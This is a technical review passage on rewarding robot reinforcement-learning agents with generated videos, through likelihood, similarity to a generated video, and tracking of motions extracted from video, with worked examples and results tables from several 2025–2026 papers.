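A general video model that has learned how objects move should give a higher likelihood to a ball that bounces normally than to one that bounces higher than its starting point. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, tested this on 12 text-to-video diffusion models by the following procedure:

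1. They rendered pairs of videos in Blender, a 3D graphics program. One video in each pair obeys the laws of physics, and the other breaks one of them, for example with an object that teleports or a shadow that points the wrong way. The camera, lighting and objects are the same in both.
2. They added the same noise to both videos, at ten noise levels.
3. The model predicted the noise, and the average denoising error over the ten levels served as a stand-in for the negative log-likelihood.
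4. They counted an error whenever the impossible video had a denoising error as low as the possible one's, or lower.

There were 12 scenarios with ten variations each, and guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The table shows four of the models and three of the scenarios.

| Error rate (%) | All 12 scenarios | Ball collision | Pendulum | Waving cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 60.8 | 63.3 | 51.7 | 78.6 |
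| CogVideoX-5B | 49.8 | 43.3 | 65.0 | 81.4 |
| Wan2.1-T2V-14B | 43.8 | 41.7 | 13.3 | 34.3 |
| Hunyuan T2V | 43.6 | 33.3 | 21.7 | 77.1 |

Hunyuan T2V was the best of the 12 models and AnimateDiff the worst. The average was 49.7%, about the same as guessing. AnimateDiff, which supplies the reward in Video-TADPoLe, ranked the impossible video above the possible one more often than not. This makes it unlikely that the walking results came from physics the model had learned, but it doesn't invalidate them, because the prompt and the figure's appearance also matter.

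Some error rates are so far above 50% that the model must have consistently preferred the wrong video. Eight of the 12 models preferred the impossible cloth more than three quarters of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models are biased towards simplicity, and that the impossible event is visually easier to model than the real one. But the impossible cloth videos include distorted cloth and scrambled frame order, which aren't obviously simpler in the way that a blurred photograph is. Rates near 50% on a single scenario are weak evidence either way, since each seems to come from only 50 to 90 pairs.

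Larger models made fewer errors, and so did most models when they received more frames at once. Newer models may therefore do better than these, which date from 2023 to early 2025. The strength of classifier-free guidance made little difference. The noise levels at which the two videos differed most depended on the model and the scenario, which is a problem for rewards such as TADPoLe's that use a narrow range of noise levels chosen in advance.

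Yuan and colleagues also asked people to rate videos that the models generated, and compared the resulting ranking of models with their ranking by error rate. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings) was 0.44, slightly higher than the 0.39 for VideoPhy, an automatic evaluator trained on human judgements. Models that generate more plausible videos therefore tend to score plausible videos better, but the correlation is too weak to choose a reward model by its generated videos alone.

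### Failures that obey physics

A model could score perfectly on this test and still be a poor reward. A robot arm that closes its gripper next to a cup obeys the laws of physics as well as one that grasps the cup. A general video model has been trained on many missed grasps, so it may correctly rate both outcomes as plausible. VIPER's model is better suited to this case because it was trained only on successes, but the two videos still differ only in the tokens around the cup.

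A reward based on the overall picture can give a positive value to a failed attempt. In a robot experiment in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), the robot missed the handle of a microwave but pulled back as if it had gripped the door. VIP, a reward based on the distance between the current state and a goal state, still gave the episode some positive reward. The paper's own reward, based on predicted motion, gave none after the miss. On a cloth-folding task, VIP responded to the robot's position instead of the fold. VIP is not a likelihood, but a likelihood reward would have the same problem because the arm covers more of the image than the gap between the gripper and the handle, and the arm moves exactly as it does in a success.

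A text description doesn't solve this either if the reward is the probability of the text. *TOPReward* (2026), which takes rewards from a model that reads both video and text, tested the log-probability of the instruction given the video so far. Apart from a constant, this is the log-likelihood ratio behind TADPoLe's reconstruction term. It worked less well than the paper's main method, which asks the model only whether the video completes the instruction. The suspected reason is that the model makes a word probable whenever the object it names is in view, such as "apple" when the instruction is to peel an apple. Luo and colleagues suspected a similar problem with nouns in TADPoLe.

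Scoring the robot's actions instead of the picture avoids some of these problems. *EVA* (2026) uses an inverse dynamics model to judge whether a robot could carry out the motion in a generated video. The researchers executed the motions in simulation and compared ten successful and ten failed attempts on each of three tasks. Successful attempts generally scored higher, but an executable motion can still fail the task, for example by missing a handle, and the paper warns that a high reward does not guarantee success.

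### Adding a signal of success

Of these remedies, only a sparse reward measures success directly, but it has to be large enough to outweigh the likelihood. Suppose every token of a frozen scene has a probability of 0.995, which gives −0.32 per frame, and an agent working on the task earns −0.83 per frame, as in the example above. The episode lasts 100 steps, and success at the end earns 1.

The likelihood reward is 0.51 lower per step when the agent works on the task than when it stands still. With a discount factor of 0.99, this difference adds up to about 32, while the success reward, discounted to the start, is 0.37. The agent therefore gains from solving the task only if the likelihood's weight is below about 0.011. At that weight, the 2.2 nats between a success and a failure in a single frame shrink to 0.02, so even a small exploration bonus could outweigh the likelihood's guidance.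 A larger success reward, or one repeated at every step after completion, allows a higher weight.

The sparse signal also has no effect until the agent first succeeds. Before that, keeping the scene still earns the most reward of anything the agent has tried, and only the exploration bonus encourages it to do something else. This may be one reason a video-model reward can lead to worse performance than the sparse signal alone, as TADPoLe did on five of the ten robot-arm tasks.

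## Rewarding similarity to a generated video

Given an image of the starting scene and a written instruction, a video model can also generate a video of the task being completed. The agent then earns a reward for making its own camera images resemble that video. This reward doesn't use the model's probabilities, so it works with any video generator, including commercial ones that only return a video file. *Dream2Reward* (2026) treats alignment with a generated video as a separate source of reward, alongside likelihood, uncertainty and discrimination.

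The generated video should end with the task complete, so the reward can depend on whether the agent has completed it. With a likelihood reward, an agent can score highly at any stage of the task, even if it never leaves the first.

Comparing the two videos pixel by pixel works poorly, because a slight shift in the image changes many pixels. An encoder therefore turns each image or clip into a list of numbers, and the program measures the cosine similarity of the two lists a and b:

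similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96. The reward can only reflect differences that the encoder preserves. If the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for a closed drawer and a slightly open one, the agent gets almost no reward for opening the drawer the first centimetre.

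### TeViR: eight frames in order

TeViR (Text-to-Video Reward) generates eight frames at the start of each attempt. Frame 0 is the real starting image, and frames 1 to 7 show the key stages of the task. Chen and colleagues trained its diffusion model on 30 expert videos per task from each of three cameras, placed to the left of the robot, above it and close to the gripper. The model generates all three views together, and the reward uses a weighted average of the similarities for the three views.

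The agent can match only the frames that it has unlocked. It unlocks the next frame when its current images are similar enough to the furthest frame unlocked so far, with a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 depending on the task. At each step the reward is the sum of three terms:

- distance = the highest similarity to any unlocked frame
- progress = 0.125 × the number of that frame, plus 1 if the similarity to the last frame is above the threshold
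- exploration = a Random Network Distillation bonus

Chen and colleagues introduced the order to stop the agent from skipping steps, such as pulling at a door without first grasping the knob. The next table uses invented similarities to show how the first two terms work together.

| Situation | Distance | Progress | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stays at the start | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
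| It matches frame 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| It matches frame 6, and the last frame above the threshold | 0.90 | 1.75 | 2.65 |

The distance term alone would favour staying at the start, because frame 0 is almost identical to what the agent already sees. Only the progress term gives the agent an incentive to move, and removing it often led to failure in the ablations.

The bonus of 1 for resembling the last frame is a less reliable substitute for a success signal, because a nearly closed window may pass a threshold of 0.8. Without the environment's sparse reward, TeViR was less stable and did not reach 100% success on several tasks, including pressing a button and closing a window. Chen and colleagues attribute this to policies that only approximate the generated video. TeViR+, which uses the environment's sparse reward instead of the bonus, learned faster and more steadily.

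On two test tasks, the close camera view alone was not enough to guide the agent, but leaving it out made training unstable when the task needed careful handling. The best weights for the camera views also differ between tasks. The view from above has a weight of 0.8 for closing a window and 0.2 for opening a drawer, so someone has to choose three weights and a threshold for each task.

TeViR generates a new video for every attempt but doesn't give it to the policy as input. Suppose the model shows the arm going left around an obstacle 60% of the time and right 40% of the time, and an attempt earns 1 if it matches the video's side and 0.5 if it doesn't. Always going left earns 0.8 on average, always going right earns 0.7, and going left 60% of the time earns 0.76. Between these two routes, the best policy is again to always take the more common one. A path through the middle would hit the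 obstacle, but it would earn even more if its similarity to both videos were 0.85.

### Noisy and wrong frames

Chen and colleagues tested how much the quality of the generated video matters by adding random noise to it or replacing some of its frames with irrelevant or out-of-order ones. They compared their method with UniPi, a planner that also generates a video of the task but then uses an inverse dynamics model to work out the actions for the robot to carry out. The table gives success rates in percent. The noise level is a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, so a lower number means more noise, and at 20 dB the noise is about a tenth as strong as the signal.

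| Damage to the generated video | UniPi, pressing a handle | TeViR, pressing a handle | UniPi, closing a window | TeViR, closing a window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Noise, 30 dB | 90.0 | 100 | 83.3 | 93.3 |
| Noise, 25 dB | 33.3 | 93.3 | 23.3 | 90.0 |
| Noise, 20 dB | 0 | 96.7 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Noise, 15 dB | 0 | 76.7 | 0 | 73.3 |
| Noise, 10 dB | 0 | 6.7 | 0 | 56.7 |
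| 12.5% wrong frames (one in eight) | 40.0 | 86.7 | 10.0 | 56.7 |
| 25% wrong frames (two in eight) | 16.7 | 26.7 | 0 | 33.3 |

UniPi fails quickly because each error in the video becomes an error in the robot's movement. TeViR's agent finds the movements itself, so it only needs a video good enough to rank its attempts. But the comparison favours TeViR in that its agents had up to two million steps of practice, while UniPi followed its plan without checking the result along the way.

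TeViR tolerates noise much better than it tolerates wrong frames, possibly because of the unlocking rule. If frame 3 shows something that never happens, the agent can't match it, so frames 4 to 6 stay locked and the progress term stops growing. The agent can still earn the bonus for the last frame, but it has to reach that frame with little guidance.

### Two tasks on a real robot

Chen and colleagues trained policies on a Franka arm to put a carrot on a plate and to open a sliding drawer. People could correct the robot during training, and an image classifier supplied the sparse success signal. The success rate was 100% on both tasks with TeViR+, compared with 65% on one and 90% on the other with the sparse signal alone. These are running averages over 20 episodes, so the 10-point gap is a difference of two episodes.

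Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 29.0% on the real robot without environmental rewards. This figure matches the relative rise from an average of 77.5% to 100%, which is 22.5 percentage points. But the runs used TeViR+, so they did include a success signal.

In a separate check of the reward on the drawer task, they scored three recorded attempts. The arm barely moved in the first, missed the handle in the second, and opened the drawer in the third. The reward ranked the attempts correctly, though three recordings are a small test. A likelihood reward handles near misses like the second attempt poorly.

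### Paying for getting closer

The same institute produced a successor that removes the incentive to stay at the start. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL*, introduce a method called DEG. They fine-tune Wan2.1, an openly available video model with 14 billion parameters, on three to five clips per task from a single camera. The model then generates a 250-frame video for each episode, and the agent earns two rewards:

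- The coarse reward is 100 times the change in similarity to a target frame since the previous step. When the similarity passes a threshold, usually 0.85, the target moves four frames ahead.
- The fine reward requires a much closer match, usually above 0.98, to any frame later than those the agent has already matched. It equals the number of the matched frame and the agent gets it only once per frame.

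An agent that stands still earns 0 from both, whereas under TeViR it would earn about 1 per step. The coarse reward also lets the agent stray somewhat from the route in the video. In a drawer-opening task, an agent with only the coarse reward learned the overall movement but didn't handle the drawer precisely. An agent with only the fine reward could grasp the handle but didn't follow the rest of the motion.

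Liu and colleagues trained their own encoder on the expert clips instead of using DINOv3, a large general-purpose image encoder. DINOv3 was sensitive to the blur in generated frames but gave nearly the same similarity to different moments of the same task, so a reward based on small changes in similarity can't work with it.

With the sparse reward added, DEG matched hand-written dense rewards on most of 16 Meta-World tasks and beat them on a few. In drawer opening, for example, the dense reward is higher when the gripper is near the handle, so the agent can get stuck pushing against it from the outside, while the generated video shows the gripper reaching over and behind the handle.

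DEG needs very little video, but it still relies on detailed human input. For example, the prompt for drawer opening describes which jaw of the gripper goes inside the handle and which stays outside, and several tasks have their own thresholds. Liu and colleagues name slow video generation as the main bottleneck.

### GenReward: a goal video and a goal frame

*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, presented at CVPR 2026, introduces GenReward, which compares the agent with both a whole generated video and one of its frames. Its video model is CogVideoX, which has 5 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on robot footage for seven days on 16 GPUs, compared with about 20 hours on one GPU for TeViR's much smaller model.

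To compute the video-level reward, the program takes 16 evenly spaced frames from what the agent has seen so far and encodes them with CogVideoX's video encoder. The reward is the cosine similarity between this encoding and the encoded goal video. It therefore depends on the overall course of the attempt and gives little information about any single action.

The frame-level reward is more precise. CLIP picks the generated frame that best fits the written task, and this becomes the goal image. The program then trains two networks, F and B, called a forward-backward representation, so that

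F(state, action) · B(goal) ≈ how often the agent will later visit the goal after this action, relative to how common the goal is in its past data

This product is the reward. Two actions that lead to similar pictures can get different rewards if only one leads towards the goal. The networks learn from the agent's own experience during the first 100,000 steps and then stay frozen.

The training formula in the paper looks incomplete. It uses the goal image in every term, so it doesn't depend on which states the agent reached. Taken literally, it would make the product settle at 1/(1 − γ) for every state and action, and the reward would carry no information. The code probably uses the observed next states in the last term, as the idea requires.

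#### Large gains from a small reward

The agent also receives the environment's reward:

reward = 0.01 × video-level reward + 0.00001 × frame-level reward + environment reward

GenReward is meant to avoid designing a reward, but the main experiments added it to the environment's hand-written dense reward. The learner was DreamerV3, and the goal videos came from real robot footage of everyday objects, which looks quite different from Meta-World.

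| Meta-World task (return) | Dense reward alone | With GenReward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out of hole | 193 | 582 |
| Bin picking | 398 | 822 |
| Shelf place | 154 | 814 |

These gains are hard to reconcile with the published settings. The program computes the two extra rewards only once every 128 steps of a 256-step episode, so the agent gets them about twice per episode. Cosine similarity is at most 1, so the video-level reward adds at most 0.02 to a return in the hundreds. The frame-level product would have to reach 100,000 to add 1. Either the listed settings differ from those used in the runs, or much of the improvement comes from something other than the extra rewards, possibly variation between runs. The reported averages are over ten episodes.

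Some control experiments do suggest that the content of the goal matters. According to the supplement to *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, choosing the goal frame at random lowered the return on a walking task from 782 to 663, close to the 640 from the environment reward alone. Using real video instead of generated video gave 784.

Errors in the generated video reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it. On the Pick Place task, the return was 454 with the dense reward, 574 with videos in which objects teleported and 796 with normal videos. In another case, CLIP chose a frame in which the gripper had not fully grasped an apple and ranked a frame showing the completed grasp second. The agent still did better than with the dense reward alone. These results could mean that the method is robust, or that the reward depends only loosely on whether the video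 shows a success.

### NIL: a walking robot from one picture

TeViR and GenReward fine-tune their video models on robot footage. Albaba, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NIL*, use a pretrained model as it is. NIL stands for "no-data imitation learning", and an early version, *NIL* (2025), dates from March 2025. It teaches simulated humanoids and a four-legged robot to move as follows:

1. The simulator renders one picture of the robot in its starting pose, and the program removes the background.
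2. A video model, usually the commercial Kling AI, receives the picture and a prompt saying what the robot is doing and that the camera follows it. It generates three videos, and the program keeps the one with the best scores for steadiness.
3. A second program raises the frame rate of the video fourfold to match the simulator's 100 steps per second.
4. The agent acts in the simulator, and at each step the program compares the rendered picture with the corresponding frame of the video.

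Training uses the same video throughout, so the agent isn't rewarded for different routes in different episodes, as can happen with TeViR. The policy receives joint positions and velocities, and only the reward depends on images.

Albaba and colleagues' reward is the sum of three equally weighted terms. For the first, a video encoder turns the last eight frames of each video into a list of numbers, and the term is the cosine similarity of the two lists. For the second, the program cuts out the robot's silhouette in both pictures and divides the area where the silhouettes overlap by the total area they cover. If each silhouette has 1,000 pixels and they share 700, this gives 700/1,300 ≈ 0.54. Both terms ignore the background, which removes one of the main weaknesses of VIPER's reward. The third term, regularization, penalizes jerky or strained movement.

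Because the agent learns in a physics simulator, it has to find a physically possible movement that looks similar to the video, even if the generated robot slides its feet or shifts its weight impossibly. Pika, one of the video models that Albaba and colleagues tried, is known for physically implausible footage but still led to high scores. Across five video models, agents did better when the generated video looked more like a rendering of real motion data.

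#### Against methods trained on motion data

The baselines learned from 25 motion-capture recordings adapted to each robot. BCO estimates the missing actions and imitates them, while AMP and GAIfO use discriminators. The table gives the environment's return, with standard errors for NIL and AMP.

| Robot | NIL | AMP | GAIfO | BCO | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1 (humanoid) | 396.1 ± 4.1 | 393.5 ± 8.0 | 347.8 | 72.0 | 400 |
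| Talos (humanoid) | 352.8 ± 40.2 | 231.1 ± 43.4 | 204.4 | 26.6 | 400 |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 356.9 ± 40.9 | 393.4 ± 17.6 | 353.1 | 21.2 | 400 |
| Unitree A1 (four legs) | 290.3 ± 6.5 | 286.9 ± 9.7 | 260.8 | 30.3 | 300 |

NIL matched AMP on two robots, with a more natural-looking gait. It did better than AMP on Talos, although neither walked well. On the G1, AMP's agent walked more naturally. In these tests, one generated video could therefore replace a set of motion recordings, which is useful for robots and animals that have none.

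The returns are a weak measure of walking, however. On the H1, an agent trained with only the regularization term scored 363.6, though it didn't walk straight and swung its legs too far. An agent trained with only the silhouette term scored 328.4 and failed to keep walking forward. Adding both video terms to regularization raised the score by about 32 points, a small gain compared with the visible difference in the gait.

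The regularization term also encourages more than smooth movement. Albaba and colleagues describe it as never positive, but their supplement includes a component that gives up to +1 per step when the robot doesn't turn. There is also a penalty of 200 for falling. Together these encourage the robot to stay upright and face forward whatever the video shows.

In three further tasks, the H1 had to sit on a chair, hang from a bar and balance on a board. NIL scored 169.5, 89.7 and 172.0, against 170.3, 89.8 and 168.3 for ordinary reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward. The regularization for these tasks includes terms from that kind of reward, such as upright posture and, for balancing, head height, so these results don't show that the video alone defined the task.

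The method also works without Kling. With two open video models, Wan and LTX, returns were similar or higher on Talos and the G1 and somewhat lower on the H1 and A1. Training on the videos that the selection step rejected caused mostly small drops in return. The largest was on the A1, from 290.3 to 240.8.

Some other methods reconstruct the robot's or person's motion from the generated video and reward the agent for following that motion, whereas NIL compares only images.

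### How the older rewards fared in other hands

Most of these experiments also reran VIPER, Diffusion Reward or TADPoLe as baselines. In Chen and colleagues' tests on eight Meta-World tasks, VIPER and Diffusion Reward without the sparse signal failed most tasks within two million steps. On the door-closing task, the Diffusion Reward agent learned the behaviour and then lost it. With the sparse signal, Diffusion Reward learned harder tasks, such as opening a door and a drawer, but more slowly than TeViR+.

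The table adds results from two other groups. The first three rows come from *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, which introduced DiTaR, and the rest come from the GenReward supplement. In each row, the new method is the one that the source paper introduced.

| Test | Task reward without a learned reward | VIPER | Diffusion Reward | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
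| 12 Meta-World tasks (success, %) | 56.8 | 39.9 | 13.1 | 94.3 |
| 4 ManiSkill tasks (success, %) | 74.6 | 40.9 | 30.8 | 87.5 |
| Real robot, offline (success, %) | | 16.7 | 26.7 | 83.3 |
| Walker Walk (return) | 640 | | 28 | 782 |
| Hopper Stand (return) | 646 | | 776 | 821 |
| Adroit door (success, %) | 60 | | 0 | 90 |
| Meta-World reach (success, %) | 25 | | 60 | 85 |

Diffusion Reward's score of 28 on Walker Walk is the most striking result, since it did well on Hopper Stand in the same series. The difference fits the earlier argument about predictable scenes, because Hopper Stand requires a steady pose and Walker Walk requires continuous movement. But both tests also used distracting backgrounds, which could have interfered with the video model in other ways.

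Distractions of this kind affect both rewards. The DiTaR experiments scored the same Meta-World expert videos under altered conditions. Turning the camera by 8 degrees changed VIPER's reward by 40.9% and Diffusion Reward's by 44.7%, and strong changes in lighting shifted them by 49.7% and 39.3%. DiTaR's reward changed less, by 28.3% and 19.4% respectively.

TADPoLe appeared only in the GenReward experiments, where it did worse than the other baselines. On the bin-picking task, its agent never touched the puck it was supposed to move. The Diffusion Reward agent grasped the puck but carried it away from the target.

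Researchers proposing a competing method ran each of these tests, and their new method had the best overall result every time. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers usually spend more time tuning their own method and these rewards are sensitive to settings. VIPER needed the right frame skip to stop its robot arms from freezing, and it improved on Meta-World when Huang and colleagues standardized its reward. Diffusion Reward's zero on the Adroit door task is hard to take at face value, because that task was among those where it had its largest advantage in the original experiments. Diffusion Reward learned difficult tasks when Chen and colleagues kept the original setting of three repeats per action, but it came last in the DiTaR experiments, which dropped that setting.

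The findings that recur across groups are more credible. Huang and colleagues had found that their method got much worse without the sparse signal, which agrees with the failures Chen and colleagues reported. VIPER did poorly on Meta-World in experiments by three groups, but worked reasonably well on simulated bodies in the XIPER experiments when only the colours differed. TADPoLe's weak results on robot-arm tasks agree with Luo and colleagues' appendix, where the sparse signal alone did better on average.

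The newer methods have had much less outside testing. Liu and colleagues tested DEG against four older rewards, including TeViR, on 12 Meta-World tasks, and DEG clearly outperformed the available baselines on ten after 500,000 training steps. But they took TeViR's results, which cover only eight of the 12 tasks, from earlier work, citing unavailable code or limited computing power. The DiTaR experiments included four older rewards and baselines, one of which learns progress from real videos, but not TeViR, GenReward or NIL.

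## Turning generated videos into motions to track

NIL and TeViR reward an agent when its camera images resemble a generated video. Other methods first measure the movement in the video as a series of positions in metres, then make the robot follow it. A reward for staying close to such a path is called a tracking reward. Lighting and background can't affect this reward during training because the robot learns from positions, not images, but any error in measuring the positions does affect it.

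### From pixels to metres

Most systems that move objects work in roughly this way:

1. The robot's camera photographs the scene. A video model receives the photograph and an instruction, and generates a video of the task.
2. A depth estimator, a network trained on ordinary footage, guesses how far each pixel in each frame is from the camera.
3. A tracking program finds the thing that should move and follows it from frame to frame.
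4. Retargeting turns this movement into one that the particular robot can perform.
5. The robot follows the result, using either a motion planner or a policy trained with a tracking reward.

The depth estimates from step 2 have no reliable units. The usual remedy is to find the scale and shift that make the first frame's estimates match measurements from the robot's depth camera. Suppose the estimator gives 1.0 for the table edge and 2.0 for the wall, and the camera measures 0.7 m and 1.1 m. The scale is then 0.4 and the shift 0.3, so a cup with an estimate of 1.5 is 0.9 m away. The program applies the same scale and shift to every later frame, so if the estimate for the cup drifts by 5%, the cup appears to move 3 cm even though it stood still.

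Step 3 can produce three kinds of motion. Body pose is the position of a person's joints in each frame. Object pose is an object's position and orientation. This is compact but only works for rigid objects. Point paths follow many individual points on an object, so they can also describe soft objects, such as a scarf being folded.

Retargeting is simple when the gripper holds an object firmly, because the offset between them stays fixed and the object's path determines the gripper's. Retargeting human motion is harder because a robot's limbs have different lengths and its joints have different limits.

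### A standard tracking reward

*InterReal* (2026), a framework for teaching humanoids to handle objects, describes the usual recipe as a weighted combination of similarities in joint pose, position, velocity and orientation. The version for positions in *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), which introduces a method called GenMimic, is

reward = exp(−[w₁d₁² + w₂d₂² + …] / σ²)

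where d is the distance between a point on the robot and its target, the weights w add up to 1, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls. With σ = 20 cm and every point 10 cm off, the reward is exp(−0.01/0.04) ≈ 0.78. At 20 cm it is 0.37, and at 40 cm it is 0.02.

The weights set how much an error in each body part lowers the reward. GenMimic gives the hands and head a weight of 4, the rest of the upper body 2 and the lower body 1, then scales the weights to add up to 1. For a body with only a hand, an elbow and a foot, they become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the hand alone is 10 cm off, the reward is 0.87. The foot alone would have to be 20 cm off to lower the reward as much.

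This reward solves one problem of the likelihood rewards, because an agent that stands still falls behind a moving target and loses reward at every step. GenMimic also ends an attempt, with a penalty, once the robot's points are more than 50 cm from their targets on average. But the reward barely distinguishes near misses from successes. With σ = 10 cm, a lid that lands 2 cm to the side of its pot earns 0.96, nearly as much as one that fits. The reward also depends on the video showing a success, since the robot earns just as much for copying a failure.

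### Which systems train a policy

A robot can follow an extracted motion without reinforcement learning. *Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Generated Videos Without Physical Demonstrations* (Patel, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RIGVid, which moves the gripper directly along the extracted path. *Dream2Flow* (Dharmarajan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) plans the real robot's movements and trains policies only for a simulated door. *Robot Learning from a Physical World Model* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces PhysWorld, which does train a policy for the task, using a simulated copy of the scene.

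| System | Video model | Extracted motion | Reinforcement learning | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenMimic | Wan2.1, Cosmos-Predict2 | Body pose | Yes, on motion capture | 29.8% in simulation, about 59% on a real humanoid |
| PhysWorld | Veo 3 | Object pose | Yes, in a reconstructed scene | 82% of 100 real attempts |
| Dream2Flow | Veo 3 (real tasks) | Point paths | Only for a simulated door | 19 of 30 real attempts |
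| RIGVid | Kling 1.6 | Object pose | No | 85% of 40 real attempts |

The tasks and the definitions of success differ, so the last column doesn't rank the systems.

### Humanoids that copy generated people

GenMimic trains its policy on 8,123 recordings from AMASS, a large collection of human motion capture, because the researchers consider generated videos too noisy for training. The tracking reward compares the simulated robot with these recordings. After training, the policy can follow a new path taken from a generated video without further learning.

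A teacher policy first learns with the simulator's full information, including how far each point is from its target. A student policy then learns to copy the teacher's actions using only what a real robot can sense, plus the next ten steps of the path.

The test set contains 428 generated videos of people gesturing, walking and handling objects. An attempt succeeds if the robot doesn't fall and stays within half a metre of the path. The teacher succeeded in 86.8% of attempts and the student in only 29.8%. Two existing tracking policies with the student's kind of information, TWIST and GMT, reached 7.5% and 4.3%. The researchers also removed parts of the method and measured the teacher's success rate:

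| Teacher policy | Motion capture (%) | Generated videos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows joint angles | 45.8 | 23.8 |
| Follows 3D points | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Follows 3D points, with weights | 97.7 | 77.4 |
| Follows 3D points, with weights and symmetry | 99.3 | 86.8 |
| Follows joint angles, with weights and symmetry | 84.0 | 40.0 |

The symmetry term encourages the policy to respond to a mirrored situation with the mirrored action, so a clean left arm can help when the right arm is noisy. It helped more on generated videos than on motion capture, where there was little left to gain. The weights nearly doubled the success rate on both, so they do more than compensate for bad videos.

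On a real Unitree G1, the researchers tried 43 of the motions and judged by eye whether the robot reproduced them. All 12 gestures made on the spot succeeded. The success rate was 40% for motions that included a step, 41% for those with a turn and 60% for the four with walking. The researchers suspect that inaccurate or physically impossible leg movements in the input caused the failures. The low weight on the lower body may also contribute, since the policy loses little reward when it skips a step.

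Several systems from 2026 train on motions taken from generated videos. *Learning Diverse Humanoid Tasks via Synthetic Video Scenarios without Real World Data* (2026) trained a G1 this way to lie down and stand up, to box, and to move a box with and without an extra half-kilogram load.

*KinoGen* (2026) equips the G1 with dexterous hands and adds the object to the reward, which tracks the robot, the object and the position of the hand relative to the object. The last term matters for contact because the first two can both have small errors when the robot isn't holding the object. For example, if the hand and the object are each 3 cm off in opposite directions, there is a 6 cm gap between them.

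*DeVI* (2026) uses a reward that follows the person's motion in 3D but compares the object only in 2D, by projecting the simulated object onto the video's camera view. This avoids errors from reconstructing the object's depth, but an object moving straight towards the camera hardly changes its place in the image. The missing information has to come from the hands, which the robot tracks in 3D.

### Learning in a copy of the scene

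PhysWorld rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator before the robot learns anything. An image-to-3D model generates each object's full shape, including the hidden back, from the video's first frame. Another model fills in the background behind the objects, and a vision-language model estimates each object's mass and friction from its type. PhysWorld then aligns the scene with gravity and lifts any object that overlaps the table. A pose tracker extracts each object's path.

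The policy starts from an ordinary plan and learns only a correction to it:

action = planned movement + learned correction

A grasping model and a motion planner produce the plan, which doesn't have to succeed on its own because the correction can repair it. On a single task, pouring a tomato from a pan onto a plate, Mao and colleagues compared the correction with a policy trained from scratch. The correction converged within a few hundred training iterations and earned more reward than the other policy did in the same training time.

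The tracking reward uses the distance itself instead of its square:

reward = w_pos × exp(−k_pos × position error) + w_ori × exp(−k_ori × rotation error)

Further terms penalize losing hold of the object and asking for movements the arm can't make. If k_pos is 10 per metre, PhysWorld's reward, which leaves out the square, is 0.37 at an error of 10 cm, the same as the squared version with σ = 10 cm. At 1 cm PhysWorld's version gives 0.90 and the squared version 0.99, so PhysWorld's robot has more to gain from the last centimetre. At 20 cm PhysWorld's gives 0.14 and the squared version 0.02, so its robot also gets a clearer signal when it is far away.

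Mao and colleagues tested PhysWorld on ten real tasks, such as putting a book on a shelf and watering flowers, with ten attempts each. It succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 67% for RIGVid, which they reran as a baseline. Grasping failures fell from 18% with RIGVid to 3% with PhysWorld, and tracking failures fell from 5% to 0%. PhysWorld also had a new kind of failure, errors in the reconstructed scene, which accounted for 7%. If these are shares of all attempts, failures that the paper attributes to dynamics changed little, from 10% to 8%.

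The choice of what to track made an even larger difference. When the robot followed the human hand in the video instead of the object, success on the book task fell from 90% to 30%, and on putting a shoe in a box from 80% to 10%. Generated hands often change shape or appear from nowhere, while the object's movement is steadier.

### Following the path with a planner

RIGVid also tracks the object, but it needs a 3D model of the object beforehand, which it builds from a short video of someone turning it in front of the camera. The arm grasps the object and repeats the object's path from the generated video while a camera tracks the object's position and rotation. If the object is more than 3 cm or 20 degrees away from where it should be, the arm goes back to the last point it reached correctly and continues from there. This lets it recover from a push or a slip without a learned policy.

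Dream2Flow tracks points in the generated video and searches for robot joint movements that keep the points on the held object close to their paths. It succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts at putting bread in a bowl, 8 of 10 at opening a toaster oven and 3 of 10 at covering a bowl with a scarf. A version of RIGVid without its pose tracker succeeded in 6, 6 and 1 of 10 attempts at the same tasks.

For the simulated door, Dharmarajan and colleagues used the point paths as a reward:

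reward = 0.75 × (closest frame / last frame) + 0.25 × (1 − tanh(10 × distance from gripper to door))

The closest frame is the one in which the door's points are nearest to their current positions. If that is frame 40 of 80 and the gripper is 5 cm away, the reward is 0.375 + 0.134 ≈ 0.51. Policies trained with this reward opened the door in 100 of 100 attempts with a Franka arm, 100 with a Spot robot and 94 with one arm of a GR1 humanoid. Those trained with a hand-written reward succeeded 99, 99 and 96 times.

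A door is a favourable case for this reward because it can only swing on its hinge, and Dharmarajan and colleagues calculated its points from the hinge angle instead of tracking them with a camera. The reward therefore measures little more than how far the door is open, so it is unsurprising that it matched a hand-written reward. A loose object, by contrast, could lie half a metre from the path and still earn the full 0.75 if the last frame were the nearest.

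### Where the errors enter

Twenty of Dream2Flow's 60 real-world attempts failed. Twelve of these failures began in the generated video, four in extracting the point paths and four in the robot's movements. In half of the video failures, an object turned into something else or a new one appeared. In one, the bread became a stack of crackers. In another, a second green bowl appeared, and the robot dropped the bread where the video had shown that bowl.

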